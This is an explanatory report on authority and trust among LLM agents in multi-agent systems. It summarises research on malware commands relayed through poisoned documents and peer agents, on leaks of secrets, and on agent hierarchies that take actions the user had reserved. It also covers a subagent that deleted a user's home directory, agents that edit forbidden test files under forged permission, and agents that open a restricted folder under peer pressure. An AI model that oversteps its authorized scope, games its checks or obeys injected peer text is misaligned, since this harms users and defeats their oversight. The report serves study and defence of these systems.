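# Authority and trust between agents in multi-agent LLM systems, and whether evidence checks change it

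## How agents talk to each other and share state

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of software agents, each driven by a large language model (LLM), that divide a job among themselves and exchange messages. One agent might read incoming receipts, another might compare them with the travel policy, and a third might hold the credentials for the company's bank account. The authority of the people involved is usually settled, with the employee submitting and the manager approving, but authority between the agents can be much vaguer. An agent with no formal right to command another (a peer agent) can still send it a message that changes what it does, or what it writes into a record that others read. This power is called operational authority, whether or not anyone granted it. The open questions are how far it reaches in practice, and whether it shrinks when agents have to produce evidence or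 when software checks an action before it takes effect.

### How a message reaches an agent

An agent is an LLM that acts through tools over several steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a goal, generates a plan in natural language, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. To call a tool, the model generates text in a fixed format, typically JSON (a notation for structured data). An ordinary program reads that text, runs the operation and returns the output to the model as more text, so the model does not access systems such as a bank or a file system directly.

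At each step, all the information given to the model is in its context window, the text it can process at once. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the agent's own earlier steps, the output of its tools and any messages from other agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives every message one of five roles (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), which the application sets, never the model. None of these roles is for "another agent", so whoever builds the system has to pick one of the five for a peer's messages, and that choice matters a good deal.

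### Direct messages, a coordinator, a shared board

In the simplest arrangement, agents write to each other directly, with no coordinator or checker in between. Sander and colleagues call designs in which all agents work at the same level "equi-level". Shared state is whatever several agents can read and change. In this arrangement, any agent with a tool that writes to shared state can change it directly, and an agent without one can change it indirectly if it can get a peer to do the writing. For example, an access list that names only the payments agent leaves out any agent that can get the payments agent to move money.

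With a coordinator, one agent hands out subtasks and collects the results. In the strict form of this design, only the coordinator writes to shared state, and the workers just report back to it. The coordinator is then the only agent that can catch a false report before it spreads. If it accepts the report, it passes the false claim on as an instruction, which the other workers have less reason to question. Developers no longer need to build this kind of system from scratch. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company added "multi-agent orchestration" to its programming interface, in beta, with the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026.

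The third arrangement is a shared board, such as a message board, memory store, code repository or ledger, that agents post to and read from. Posting itself changes the shared state, so any agent with permission to post can change it. Agents don't have to address their posts to anyone. An agent that reads the board later sees whatever is there, which may or may not include a record of who wrote it.

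Real systems mix the three, and the mix can change while the system runs. In the most dynamic designs that Sander and colleagues describe, the roles, the relationships and even the number of agents change during a run, so which agents can write to the ledger may change too.

### Claims, requests and permissions

Before LLMs, engineers tried to make the purpose of each message explicit. KQML, a language for software agents from the early 1990s, had message types called performatives, such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, FIPA ACL, gave every message a formal structure with fields for sender, receiver and content. A receiving program could identify a message's purpose from its type. LLM agents can write to each other in ordinary prose, where a single line can serve several purposes.

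Suppose a company has an intake agent, which reads expense forms, and a payments agent, which can send money and mark items as paid in the ledger. Company rules require a manager to approve each expense. No manager has approved a $100 taxi expense, but the intake agent sends the payments agent this message: "The taxi expense is $100. It is approved. Please pay it."

The first sentence is a factual claim, which the payments agent could check against the receipt. The last is a request, and whether to act on it depends on whether the intake agent may ask for payments and whether this one falls within the job. The middle sentence is a claim of permission, which is harder to handle because it is worded as a fact but works as an approval if the payments agent accepts it. Authorization is permission for a specific action from someone entitled to give it (a principal, here the manager). The payments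 agent has only received a report that authorization exists. That report could be wrong even if the intake agent is not malicious or compromised, since the agent may have misread a field marked "submitted". A perfect record on receipts wouldn't help much either, because reporting taxi fares accurately doesn't give an agent the power to approve them.

The message would be risky even without "please pay it". Kariyappa and Suh (2026) explain why in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, using the example of an email agent whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company. An outsider writes to ask when the next model will be released. If the user has asked the agent to summarise new emails, the question is data to report. If the user has asked it to respond to new emails, the same question carries an implied instruction to answer, which conflicts with the system prompt.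 Similarly, an agent preparing a weekly summary would treat "it is approved" as information to include, while an agent under a standing order to pay every approved expense would treat it as a command to pay.

### From delivery to commit

A peer agent's message must pass through several stages before it can cause a $100 loss, and an experiment that measures one stage may reveal little about the next.

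| Stage | What has happened | The $100 expense |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The text is in the receiver's context window | The payments agent has the line "It is approved" in front of it |
| Believed | The receiver treats the claim as true in its reasoning or its answers | Its plan now includes "manager has approved the taxi expense" |
| Requested | The receiver calls a tool to act on the message | It generates a call to the payment program for $100 |
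| Committed | The action takes effect | The bank sends the money and the ledger entry changes to "paid" |

("Requested" refers to the payments agent's own call to its tool. The intake agent's "please pay it" is a request too, but at that point it is only part of what the system delivered.)

The stages usually run in this order, but an agent can skip one or stop early. It can make the call without treating the claim as true, because another agent asked it to. It can also accept the claim and do nothing, because paying is not its job. "Believed" is the hardest stage to observe, since researchers have to infer it from what the agent writes or does afterwards. The term doesn't imply that the agent has an inner life.

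The gap between the last two rows, "requested" and "committed", matters most for safety. The model generates the call, but ordinary software carries it out, and that software can first check the approvals database for the manager's approval, however convincing the intake agent's message was. Without such a check, a call is committed almost as soon as the model requests it. Changing shared state is also a kind of commit. If the payments agent declines to pay but copies "approved" into the ledger's status column, the next agent to open the ledger will find an official-looking entry based only on another agent's message.

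### Ranking instructions by source

When a context window holds text from many sources, a model needs a rule for whose instructions to follow. The standard rule is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. Developers train the model to follow the more trusted source when two instructions conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the hierarchy as ranking trust by message role, with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. This ranking offers a principled defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides commands in a web page or email that the agent will read. The hidden command arrives as tool output, so the model should follow the user's instruction instead.

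Kariyappa and Suh write the rule down formally, with the order system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool. Let I be the set of all instructions in the context and ℓ(i) the privilege level of instruction i. The instructions the model should follow are then

A = I \ { i ∈ I : some j ∈ I conflicts with i, and ℓ(j) ≻ ℓ(i) }

or, in words, everything except the instructions that clash with one of higher rank. A model can fail to apply this in three ways. It can overlook a relevant instruction, it can find both instructions and rank them wrongly, or it can reason its way to the right ranking and then produce a response that violates it. Length makes things worse. In one synthetic test, Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, to answer only in English and later asked for a reply in French. With one harmless exchange in between, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time; with eight,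 it never did. Yet the same model could spot the conflict almost perfectly when the researchers asked it to do nothing else. A chatty team of agents produces exactly this kind of padding between the developer's rule and the moment when the rule applies.

In the taxi fare example, the developer's instruction is "pay approved expenses" and the intake agent's message is "it is approved". These do not appear to conflict, because the message satisfies the developer's condition. Kariyappa and Suh define conflict broadly enough to cover this case, since they include any action outside the scope that higher-ranked principals authorized. But to notice the conflict, the model would have to know that no manager approved the expense, and the intake agent has told it that the expense is approved. Ranking sources determines whose orders take priority, but it gives much less protection against a low-ranked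 source that supplies a false premise for a high-ranked order.

Zhang and colleagues criticise the hierarchy for having too few roles for an agent that takes instructions from system prompts, skill files, tools, group-chat members of different standing and other agents. Their alternative, the Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy, puts a numbered tag around each instruction and adds one general rule at the top of the prompt, for example that lower numbers take priority. The surrounding software can assign the numbers by source, following the developer's rules, and the end user cannot set them. A designer could this way rank a coordinator above a worker and a worker above a web page, even when text from all three arrives under the same message role.

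Zhang and colleagues tested whether current models can follow such a scheme, using a benchmark of 853 tasks, 427 in coding and 426 in general instruction-following, with up to 12 levels of privilege. The conflicts are open and are not disguised as attacks. Frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.4, got around 40% of the tasks right, and accuracy fell as the number of levels rose. But the scoring is strict. A model passes a coding task only if its code works and obeys every winning style instruction, of which there are six on average. A model that obeyed each of six instructions 86% of the time, independently, would pass about 40% of such tasks, so the overall score makes failure on any single conflict look more common than it is. It is more worrying that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost over 8% when the researchers changed only the format of the tags. The scheme also assumes that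 the privilege values are correct. If the software attaches the manager's number to a message from the intake agent, a model that follows the scheme correctly will give that message the manager's priority.

### The developers' published rules

The companies that train these models publish the rules they intend the models to follow. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Models often depart from what these documents describe. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the latest version of its Model Spec.

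OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command", which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which ones apply in a given situation. The first Model Spec had four levels, which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists as platform, developer, user and tool. By October 2025 the Spec had five levels with authority: root (fixed rules in the Spec itself), system, developer, user and guideline. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or otherwise untrusted text inside any other message ranked below these and had no authority, so a model should treat instructions in them as information.

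OpenAI's lists of roles and ranks don't include other agents, so a peer's message presumably takes its rank from the role under which the application delivers it. If the application passes the intake agent's message along as tool output, "please pay it" has no authority. If the application pastes the same words, unquoted, into a user message, they have the same authority as the human user's words. Wrapping them in JSON within that user message removes the authority again. The rank doesn't depend on who the intake agent is or whether it is right. Even when the message has no authority to give instructions, a payments agent may still rely on "It is approved" as information.

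OpenAI also lets a developer or user delegate some of their authority to a source that would otherwise have none. The delegation can be partial. In one example, a shop's assistant should adopt a customer's quoted wish for a certain sign-off but ignore the quoted demand for free shipping. If a developer writes "pay whatever the intake agent marks as approved", the rules let the model act on that agent's approvals, so it may pay for things the agent approved by mistake. When it is unclear where an instruction came from or who handled it, the model should lean towards asking for confirmation before it does anything with serious consequences. In another example, a user sends the model to an internal wiki page for new security procedures, and the page contains orders to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should stop and ask, even though the user told it to follow the page.

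For longer jobs, OpenAI adds a "scope of autonomy", an agreed limit on tools, cost, time and acceptable side effects. Only the original user or developer can widen it, so under this rule a peer agent can't raise the budget by announcing a bigger one. An agent that delegates work must hold its sub-agents, and their sub-agents, to the same scope and to any later order to stop.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version reorganises the guidance around five values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists an updated chain of command among the changes. thezvi compared the old and new texts and judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", but found a new note that a model should not get round a restriction through delegation or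 indirect action. This closes a loophole for teams of agents, in which an agent that isn't allowed to pay an expense asks one that is allowed to pay it.

The new text also has a case similar to the taxi fare. According to Clubic's *ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model allowed to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking must still stop if a problem with the bank details comes up. The amount is within the limit and the permission is real, so this payment is better authorized than the intake agent's $100.

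## When an agent carries out a peer's request

Under OpenAI's published rules, a peer agent's request has no authority of its own, only that of the role under which the application delivers it. Models may not follow these rules. One way to check is to send a model the same request by different routes and compare when it complies. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of test with an instruction to install and run malware, which every model should refuse.

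### One harmful command, three routes

The researchers tested 18 models in versions dated from November 2024 to July 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In the direct route, a malicious user gave the command to an agent that could run programs on a Linux machine. In the document route, an innocent user asked an ordinary question, and the agent looked up a document in which the attacker had hidden the command. In the peer route, the agent that read the poisoned document could not run programs, so it passed the command to a second agent that could.

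The researchers tried each of six versions of the malicious prompt up to three times and counted a model as vulnerable to a route if any attempt worked. By that standard, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) were vulnerable when the prompt came from the user, 15 (83.3%) when it came from the document and all 18 when it came from the peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B had resisted the prompt from the document, and Llama 4 had resisted it from both the document and the user, but all three ran the command when another agent sent it.

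If a model counts as failing whenever at least one version of the prompt succeeds, failure rates move towards 100% for every source of the command. The researchers' detailed results also allow each version to be scored separately for each model. Scored this way, models ran the command in about 74% of cases when it came from the user, 58% when it came from the document and 81% when it came from the peer. The peer was still the most effective source, but its lead over the user was modest and varied widely between models. Claude 4 Opus ran the command in two of the six versions for the user and five for the peer, and Llama 4 went from none to four. Seven models ran it equally often for both, and five were slightly more compliant with the user. All the large increases came from the four models that had refused the user most often.

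It isn't clear that the sender's identity caused even those increases, because two other things changed along with it. The user's prompt and the hidden text both used pushy language to rush the model past its caution, while the peer passed on only the command. Pushy language may persuade one model and alarm another, so removing it could have moved the results in either direction. The researchers also wrote in the receiving agent's system prompt that other agents invoke it to complete specific operations. This is close to the delegation that OpenAI's rules allow, so a receiver that ran the command was partly following its developer's instructions. A clean test would vary the sender while keeping the wording and the system prompt fixed.

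A smaller experiment with weaker tools helps separate the explanations. Lupinacci and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only for checking a network connection. A harmful command from the user or a document could still get through this tool. The same command from a peer agent failed on all three models, because the receiving agent kept only the network address it needed from the message. When the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the peer's command worked on all three models again.

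Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. This explanation fits the results with weaker tools better than special deference to peers does, since an agent that simply deferred would have passed the whole message to the network tool. It also fits the direct route, where five models ran the command after recognising that it was malicious. The percentages were measured on models that developers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would comply.

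A model could easily rate other agents as worse partners than humans and still run whatever they pass along. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie et al., 2024) reported that models sent more money to humans than to other agents in a trust game, where one player decides how much to send, the experimenters multiply the amount, and the recipient decides how much to give back. This older finding seems to suggest that agents would be reluctant to carry out a peer's request, but the sender in a trust game is betting on what the recipient will do next, and nobody has instructed it to send anything. An agent that runs a peer's command only has to treat the command as part of its job, whether or not it expects anything good from the peer.

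### Telling an agent whom to trust

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, varied trust directly. In each of their 19 invented scenarios, one agent (the custodian) controls something sensitive and another (the seeker) wants it. In one, an employee asks a manager for the code to a gold warehouse because the warehouse is on fire. Others are set on a deep-sea expedition or in a Mars colony. They ran 1,488 conversations with four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Llama-3-8B, a small open model) and three software frameworks for connecting agents. All tools were switched off, so the experiment measures what an agent discloses, not which commands it would run.

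Trust was set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The paper describes this number as feeding into one function that controls how readily the custodian refuses or asks for verification, and another that controls how much detail it adds. But the published prompts express trust as a sentence telling the custodian either that it doesn't trust Jay at all or that it trusts him very much.

The main measure is the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the custodian's final output contains more than the task requires. If O is the output of one conversation, A* is the minimum needed and n is the number of conversations at trust level τ, then

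OER(τ) = (1/n) Σ 1[O \ A* ≠ ∅]

where the bracket counts 1 if anything is left over and 0 if not. In the strict version, A* is empty and any sensitive item counts as exposure. The table gives the rates in AgentScope, the main framework, along with the results of two defences that the researchers tried on DeepSeek and Llama.

| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
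| GPT, no defence | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen, no defence | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek, no defence | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, secret split up | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, guardian agent | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B, secret split up | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian agent | 9% | 24% | 36% |

Exposure rose with trust in all four models. Part of that rise may be built in, if the trust setting was designed to make the custodian refuse less. Writing "you trust Jay very much" into an agent's prompt also gives Jay some standing, so an agent that tells him the code to a burning warehouse is arguably interpreting its instructions sensibly. But trusting someone is different from permitting them to see a secret. Many of the same prompts told the custodian to keep the secret safe, and a sentence about a colleague's reliability was often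 enough to outweigh that order.

The choice of framework mattered about as much as trust did. With DeepSeek at the lowest trust setting, exposure was 12% in AgentScope, 26% in LangGraph and 38% in AutoGen. The gap of about 26 percentage points between AgentScope and AutoGen matches DeepSeek's average increase from the lowest trust setting to the highest. Xu and colleagues also rank the frameworks by sensitivity to trust, measured as the variance of the exposure rate across the three trust settings. They put LangGraph first, at 0.0296, but under their own formula its three rates (26.1%, 46.2% and 46.8%) have a variance of only about 0.009, well below AgentScope's 0.0268. That ranking is therefore doubtful, although exposure rose with trust in all three frameworks.

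The paradox in the title is that trust is supposed to help agents finish their work while making them leak more. The evidence that it helps is weak. Llama's reported task success rates (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its exposure rates. In many scenarios the seeker's task is to obtain the secret, so a success and a leak could be the same event.

One defence splits the secret among several custodians so that no single one can reveal the whole. The other uses a guardian agent, which coaches the custodian on confidentiality and checks its replies before they go out. At the highest trust setting, both cut exposure by about a fifth for DeepSeek and by nearly half for Llama, but more than a third of the conversations still leaked something. Splitting the secret raised exposure at low trust. The researchers attribute this to the extra messages between custodians, which count as slight exposure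 under their strict measure even when they contain no personal data.

### What happens to the user's limits

In the cases so far, the receiving agent got the request directly from whoever made it. In a longer chain, the person who set the limits may be several handoffs away from the agent that holds the payment tool, and each agent in between restates the job. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Xu) measured whether these handoffs preserve the user's limits when there is no attacker.

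MasDrift is a benchmark of 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task has steps that the agents must complete and actions that the user has reserved for later approval. In one finance task, the user wants the agents to check pending supplier payments and prepare the batch, but not to issue or post anything before the user approves, even though the tools for issuing and posting payments are available. An average task has about four required steps and three reserved actions, and 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible.

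The researchers gave these tasks to a single agent, to networks of two, four or eight peers that could hand work to one another, and to hierarchies. In a hierarchy, supervisors divide up the work and only the workers at the bottom use the tools. On average across five models, the single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, the peer networks in 0.7%, and the hierarchies in 11.7%. The hierarchies also completed every required step more often, in 97.1% of tasks compared with about 86% for the other arrangements.

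Deeper hierarchies did worse. With one level of supervision, the agents overstepped in 2.7% of tasks, and with three levels in 19.8%, while completion rose by only 4.6 points. The number of agents doesn't explain this, because a network of eight peers has as many agents using tools as a three-level hierarchy has workers. (Deeper hierarchies also involve more handoffs and more tool calls, so the experiment can't pin the increase on depth alone.)

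The next table shows the share of tasks in which each model's agents carried out a reserved action. The last column shows how often the user's limit had weakened or disappeared by the time it reached the worker. Another LLM judged this by reading the full record of each run.

| Model | Single agent | Eight peers | Three-level hierarchy | Limit lost in three-level hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
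| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.2% | 0.3% | 33.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.7% | 1.2% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.3% | 0.8% | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 50.5% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to paraphrasing. They argue that a peer that receives the user's request acts on it directly, whereas a supervisor paraphrases it for the worker. They found that more than 70% of losses happened at the first handoff, regardless of the hierarchy's depth.

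But the paper's own figures don't fit this explanation well for most of the models. Qwen's three-level hierarchy overstepped in 33.5% of tasks, yet the judge flagged the limit as weakened or missing in only 1.3%. Even if every lost limit had led to a violation, that would account for only a small share of the violations. The judge detected 83% of the losses in a check against human ratings, so the ones it missed can't plausibly explain the difference. In four of the five models, most of the workers that overstepped seem to have had the limit in their context and acted anyway.

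This case fits the definition of constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026): a safety limit loses its practical force during a run, even if it still appears in the prompt or the summary. Why a worker would ignore a limit it can read is an open question. It might take the supervisor's assignment as the approval that the user was holding back, much as the payments agent might accept "It is approved" from the intake agent. MasDrift doesn't test this explanation.

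GPT-5.6 Sol shows the opposite pattern. Its supervisors dropped or weakened the limit in about half of the tasks, but its workers almost never took a reserved action. That changes when the workers run on a cheaper model. With Sol as the lead and GPT-5.4 Nano as the workers, the hierarchies overstepped in 24.9% of tasks on average, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol teams and about 9% for all-Nano teams. The mixed team combines a lead that often drops or weakens the limit with workers that are more likely to take reserved actions. A company would choose this arrangement to save money, with an expensive model planning the work and cheap ones carrying it out, but testing Sol alone would give little hint of the problem.

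Xu and colleagues compare this with an incident from July 2026. By their account, a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full file-system access, which the user's request had not authorized. If the software had confined the subagent to the project directory, a bad handoff could not have done this much damage.

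### Going back to the original request

The same researchers tried two ways of preserving the limits. Both start with a separate agent that reads only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes one rule for each tool. The rule says what the tool may be used on and when. A monitor then gives each call two scores. The scope score ρ is 0 if the call fits the rule, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit. The stage score ζ is 0 if the original request already authorizes the tool, 1 if the user must approve first and 2 if the tool is off limits. The stricter score decides:

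verdict = max(ρ, ζ)

A verdict of 0 allows the call, 1 requires the user's confirmation, and 2 blocks it. For example, if an agent issues a payment from the right batch before the user has approved it, the call scores 0 for scope and 1 for stage, so the monitor requires confirmation.

In the Source version, the rules stay outside the team and the monitor checks every call against the original set. In the Chain version, each agent passes the rules down with the work and may tighten but never loosen them. Chain eliminated the unauthorized actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of required calls, which lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points. Agents couldn't foresee which tools the workers further down would need, so they tightened the rules too much. Source reduced unauthorized actions in every model configuration without eliminating them. It blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and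 changed completion by at most 4.5 points.

The main runs probably understate how much protection Source can give. No real user was available, so the experiment automatically approved every call that the monitor flagged for confirmation. Some of the remaining violations may be payments or emails that a real user would have stopped. However, a real user asked to confirm many calls might start approving them without reading.

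### Whether the arrangement matters

Flat teams aren't safer than hierarchies for every kind of task, although they look safer in MasDrift. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares similar arrangements when a malicious user asks for something harmful. The user never had a legitimate request, so no permission is lost as agents pass it along, and the outcome depends on whether any agent refuses. The table shows how often teams of GPT-4o agents completed the harmful task in three settings.

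| Arrangement | Web browser | Writing code | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists in a fixed chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists as peers | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The coordinator arrangement was the most dangerous for browser tasks, and the chain was the most dangerous for code. Peers were safer than a single agent on browser tasks but about twice as dangerous as a single agent when writing code. The desktop results cover only 44 harmful tasks, so the gap between 9.1% and 15.9% is a difference of three tasks.

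Hagag and colleagues suggest that dividing up a task hides its purpose. A specialist that only clicks buttons sees an instruction to click a button, while each peer sees the whole goal and can refuse it. In the code chain, a design agent passes its work to a coding agent, and a harmful request can look like an ordinary specification by the time it arrives. Some of the results support this explanation. Delegation by itself wasn't the problem in the browser tasks, since a coordinator with a single executor completed only 5% of the harmful ones, half the rate of an agent working alone. With two specialists, the rate rose to 38%.

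Hidden purpose is evidently not the whole explanation, since specialists under a coordinator still completed harmful tasks when they could see the full history. The researchers gave all the agents a shared memory of the team's actions, observations and reasoning. In teams with a coordinator, harmful completions rose from 31% to 33% in the browser and from 17.5% to 23.8% in code. In peer teams writing code, they fell from 20.6% to 15%. Most of the MasDrift workers that overstepped also seem to have had access to the user's limit.

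Agents sometimes refuse a coordinator's assignment. In code tasks with three specialists, the coordinator refused 13.8% of the harmful requests at the planning stage, and the specialists refused another 38.8% after receiving their part of the work.

GPT-5.4, a newer model, resisted much better, completing at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the code tasks in any of these arrangements. It was weaker on the desktop, where it completed 11.4% alone, 15.9% with a coordinator and one executor, and 6.8% with a coordinator and four specialists. But better refusal of harmful requests may not carry over to MasDrift's problem. Paying a supplier is ordinary, and the payment is wrong only because the user hasn't approved it yet, so a worker that looks only for signs of harm will find none.

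## When peers report breaking a rule or claim permission

A peer can influence an agent without asking it for anything. Suppose a second payments agent posts on a shared board that it has been paying taxi expenses without waiting for the manager's approval. The post contains no instruction for the instruction hierarchy to rank, but the first payments agent could still take it as a sign that the approval rule no longer matters. A post that says "the manager has waived approval for taxis" goes further by explicitly claiming permission.

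Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested messages like these, and their results seem to conflict. In one, agents never broke a rule after hearing that a peer had. In the other, they almost always broke it once enough teammates had.

### One peer's report and one forged permission

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave agents seven software repairs from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks with contradictory requirements. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy.) Each task contained a real bug and a test that conflicted with the correct behaviour, so an agent could fix the bug and still fail the test. Agents could pass only by editing the test file, which the instructions forbade. They could also stop, refuse or escalate to a human. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

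Every run began with a user message explaining the contradiction and noting that editing the test would produce a pass but was out of scope. In the control runs, the message contained nothing else. In the peer runs, it also said that "Agent-22" had edited the test and completed the task. Half of these messages ended by saying that Agent-22 received no penalty, and the other half by saying that its change was blocked and reversed as a violation. In the remaining runs, the message included a forged note, signed "principal", that allowed the agent to edit the test for this task only. Zhang counted any edit to the test file, even if the agent later undid it.

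The experiment used two system prompts. The strict one put the tests out of scope and told agents never to treat "a peer's behavior or an unpunished precedent as authorization". Zhang ran this prompt with restricted tools, where an agent had to write a formal patch to change a file, and with open tools, which included a command line and a text editor. The benchmark's own prompt forbade editing the tests and told agents to stop if the tests were flawed, but it didn't mention peers. Zhang ran it only with restricted tools.

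The table combines all three setups and shows how many runs included an edit to the test file.

| Model | Control | Peer's report | Forged permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 16 | 0 of 33 | 2 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 14 |

Sol edited the file only under the strict prompt with open tools, in 2 of 7 runs. Gemini edited it only under the benchmark prompt, in 1 of 5 runs, and restored it on the next turn.

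Each combination of model, setup and condition has only two to seven valid runs. The finding about peer reports is the best supported, with no edits in 104 runs, but those runs all reuse the same seven tasks. Even if Sol's 33 runs were independent, zero edits would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

The forged note's effect on Sol is less certain. With open tools, Sol made edits in two of 25 runs, both among the seven with the forged note. If the note had no effect, both edits would still fall in those seven runs about 7% of the time. The agents' visible reasoning and messages provide better evidence that Sol took the note seriously. Zhang read them and found that Sol treated the edit as a real option in five of the seven runs with the note and in none of the other 18. In one of the two runs with an edit, Sol looked up the project's official fix online and verified it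 before changing the test, but nobody had authenticated the permission it accepted.

With restricted tools and the same strict prompt, Sol considered the edit in one of seven runs with the forged note and never made it. Open tools make an edit easier, but they also let an agent do much more, so Zhang doesn't claim that convenience caused the difference. Zhang also ran five harder tasks, only with the strict prompt and open tools. They produced one more edit, which fits Sol's pattern with forged permission.

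The forged note also differs from a peer's claim of permission. It was signed in the name of the human in charge and arrived inside the user's message, so it had the user's rank, below the system prompt's. In the taxi example, it is closer to a fake note from the manager than to the intake agent's "It is approved." The experiment doesn't show what Sol would do if a peer claimed, in its own name, that someone had granted permission.

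The strict prompt's explicit warning about peers could explain why peer reports had no effect. In one run, Fable echoed the prompt's wording in its reasoning, dismissing Agent-22's precedent as "not authorization". But the models also made no edits in 30 runs that combined a peer report with the benchmark prompt, which has no such warning. The warning therefore can't be the whole reason, although the benchmark prompt does repeat its ban on editing tests in capital letters.

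Peer reports did change Fable's behaviour in one way. Under the benchmark prompt, it escalated to a human in 6 of 14 runs after hearing about Agent-22, and in none of the 14 runs without a peer report. Fable didn't imitate the violation, and seems to have escalated in order to report it.

### Many peers changing their minds

The contrasting result comes from Check Point, a security company. Laurmaa, one of its research engineers, describes the experiment in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, which ends by recommending Check Point's product for controlling agents. The article identifies the model only as a leading frontier model, so outsiders can't repeat the test on it. Check Point released the results on October 12, 2026, according to @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, which cautions that they come from a single model in one controlled scenario.

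The agent worked in a finance team and had to complete a report. The file it needed was in a folder that its instructions told it not to open, so it could obey only by reporting that it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a shared board of updates from ten teammates, which the researchers had written in advance. They repeated each condition hundreds of times and measured how often the agent opened the folder. They adjusted the scenario so that the agent would open it roughly half the time without any intervention.

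| Series | What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | No intervention | 33% |
| Arguments | Insisted that the restriction was gone and that several of them had read the file | 11% |
| Arguments | Weighed the cost of three blocked tickets against a brief look at the folder | 9% |
| Arguments | Asked the agent to return an earlier favour | 17% |
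| Single reversal | No intervention | 33% |
| Single reversal | One teammate changed its mind | 48% |
| Main experiment | Nobody changed their mind | 44% |
| Main experiment | Four teammates changed their minds | 74% |
| Main experiment | Eight teammates changed their minds | 98% |

In a reversal, a teammate first posted that it would respect the rule, then later posted that it had reconsidered and opened the file. It gave no reason and didn't ask the agent to do the same. Arguments had the opposite effect. When a teammate said the agent was choosing the worse option, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical".

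Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like new information, while a teammate that argues for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as pressure. That is plausible, but the reversal runs differed in two ways, since nobody pushed the agent and the teammates had previously agreed with the rule. The teammates' example alone can't explain the difference, because the teammates that insisted the restriction was gone also said that several of them had read the file, and violations still fell. Laurmaa doesn't report a run in which the team quietly opened the folder from the start, without arguing or having promised to comply, which would be a useful comparison.

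In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never cited a teammate as its reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of these cases, so the finding is based on roughly 40 explanations. Those referred to an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied.

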